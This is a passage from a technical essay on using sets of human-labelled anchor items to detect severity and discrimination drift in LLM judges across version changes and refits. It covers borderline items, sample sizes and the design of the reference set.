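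But these tests used only the thresholds for separation and pass/fail disagreement. The ranking check, applied as written, would have stopped the GPT pair earlier, because the two versions' rankings correlated at 0.85 with each other, below their correlations of 0.89 and 0.92 with their own repeats. It would have stopped Qwen too. Almost any update probably changes the ranking a little, so a team needs to decide how much reordering it can accept.

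### Judges as raters

Human examiners who rank essays alike can still differ in severity, meaning how low they mark overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the methods used for human examiners to 12 language models, which each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation did not reveal the 219-point gap between the most lenient and strictest models.

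All five version changes in the study changed the grader's severity, by 19 to 133 points, with some making it more lenient and others stricter. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points stricter from 4.5 to 4.6. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

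Between the Brazilian essays and a set of English ones, the models' severity relative to human raters changed by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations, and 5 of 11 models changed enough for Sunkavalli to flag them. The cause is unclear because the collections differ in language, scale and type of essay. But asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones on the same Brazilian essays changed severity by almost as much. An anchor set is therefore weak evidence of a grader's severity on other material or under another rubric.

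Even a well-matched set of reference items corrects only the grader's average error. Calibrating one strict model with 100 human-scored essays cut the share of all essays it wrongly failed at a pass mark of 600 from 56% to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%.

### What anchors can miss

Clear-cut anchors may not reveal a shift confined to borderline items. Suppose a refit makes a grader accept ten percentage points more of the borderline answers and doesn't change its other verdicts. If 20 of 200 anchors are borderline, two verdicts change, too few to distinguish from noise. A betting method that draws anchors at random has the same difficulty. When only a tenth of the anchors are affected, the average gap changes a tenth as much, and the method needs roughly a hundred times as many scores to detect the change.

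Some evidence supports including borderline items in the set. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each permitted answer. Most of the irrelevant cues added, such as a claim about what other people prefer, mainly reversed verdicts the model had been unsure of. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested a much larger change, replacing a strict safety policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe. A change of standard that large would be hard to miss on a mixed set of anchors, but detecting small changes requires borderline items.

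Anchors can also misstate the size of a shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 elsewhere. Zhang and Yang take this as a warning that anchors can overstate a change, but the two estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain the difference. There is stronger evidence that anchors can understate a change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 stricter than its predecessor on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the other proposals, a difference too large to be chance. A team should use anchors to detect a change, then measure its size on a random sample of current outputs.

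If the grader reads several outputs in one session, scoring the anchors separately will miss any shift caused by earlier verdicts in the prompt. Placing anchors inside live sessions would detect that shift, but the product's outputs around the anchors could then affect their scores, so a change could come from either the product or the grader. Scoring the anchors both ways would show whether the session is the cause.

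Finally, anchors show that a grader changed, but they can't show that skewed data caused the change, because a refit also brings new examples, a different random start, and possibly new annotators. If the grader was trained on pass/fail labels with log loss, the size of the shift is a clue. When selection by outcome raises the share of acceptable answers in the training data from 50% to 80%, every anchor's log-odds should rise by about 1.39. A better test is to refit the grader twice on the new data, once after thinning it to the old mix and once after thinning it randomly as a control. If the anchor scores return to their old level only in the first refit, the mix caused the shift. This is a small version of the crossed training experiment.

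### Building a set that would catch the drift

Most of the reference items should be ones that several people, labeling in mixed order, judged borderline. Detecting a ten-point shift in verdicts takes about 150 to 230 borderline items, by the earlier calculation for two copies scoring the same items. Fewer will do if the grader returns probabilities. If the change in log-odds from one version to the next has a standard deviation of 1 across items, about 47 items give an 80% chance of detecting the same shift. The 24 anchors that Zhang and Yang found sufficient are for coarser diagnoses, such as a loss of resolution.

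Both outcomes should be well represented, among the borderline items and among a smaller number of clear ones. Otherwise a shift in strictness can look like a change in d'. After a refit on mostly acceptable answers, the patterns to look for are:

| What happened to the grader | Borderline items most people accept | Borderline items most people reject | Clear items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift toward the majority | More accepted | More accepted | Little change |
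| Drift toward the minority | Fewer accepted | Fewer accepted | Little change |
| Worse discrimination | Fewer accepted | More accepted | Possibly more errors |

If the reference set contained only acceptable items, the second and third rows would look the same. The team should report each column separately, since an average over the whole set would hide these differences.

The anchors have to stay out of the training data, the examples in the prompt and the set used to choose the cut-off. A grader that has learned the anchors' labels could score them perfectly while its standard shifted on all other items. The prompt should also stay the same during the comparison. Weng and colleagues found that moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without changing its meaning, reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs.

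That normal variation differs a lot between judges. Repeating an identical prompt changed 0.7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 6.8% of GPT-5.4-mini's. The team should therefore have each version score the set several times, immediately before and after every refit, and keep the results. If a judge becomes unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's did partway through the study, the team can no longer obtain a baseline from it. It also helps to decide beforehand how large a shift matters. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for the effect lay above five percentage points, which avoids alarms over tiny but statistically significant changes.

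Fixed reference items become outdated as policies make subtler mistakes, so a team also needs fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system in which people label about 300 new outputs each week, drawn in fixed proportions from those the judge passed, sent for revision or dropped. The allowed gap between the judge's labels and the human labels widens when people disagree more among themselves. This avoids penalizing the judge for hard material, but it also allows the most error on samples with many borderline items, where drift would show first. Mixing a few old reference items into the weekly labeling would show whether the annotators had drifted too.

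A grader that developers refit often, for example on the outputs of an improving policy, can drift in steps too small to detect. A shift of 0.2 in log-odds takes an item from even odds to a 55% chance of acceptance. Five such shifts in the same direction take it to 73%. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the first version as well as the one it replaces.
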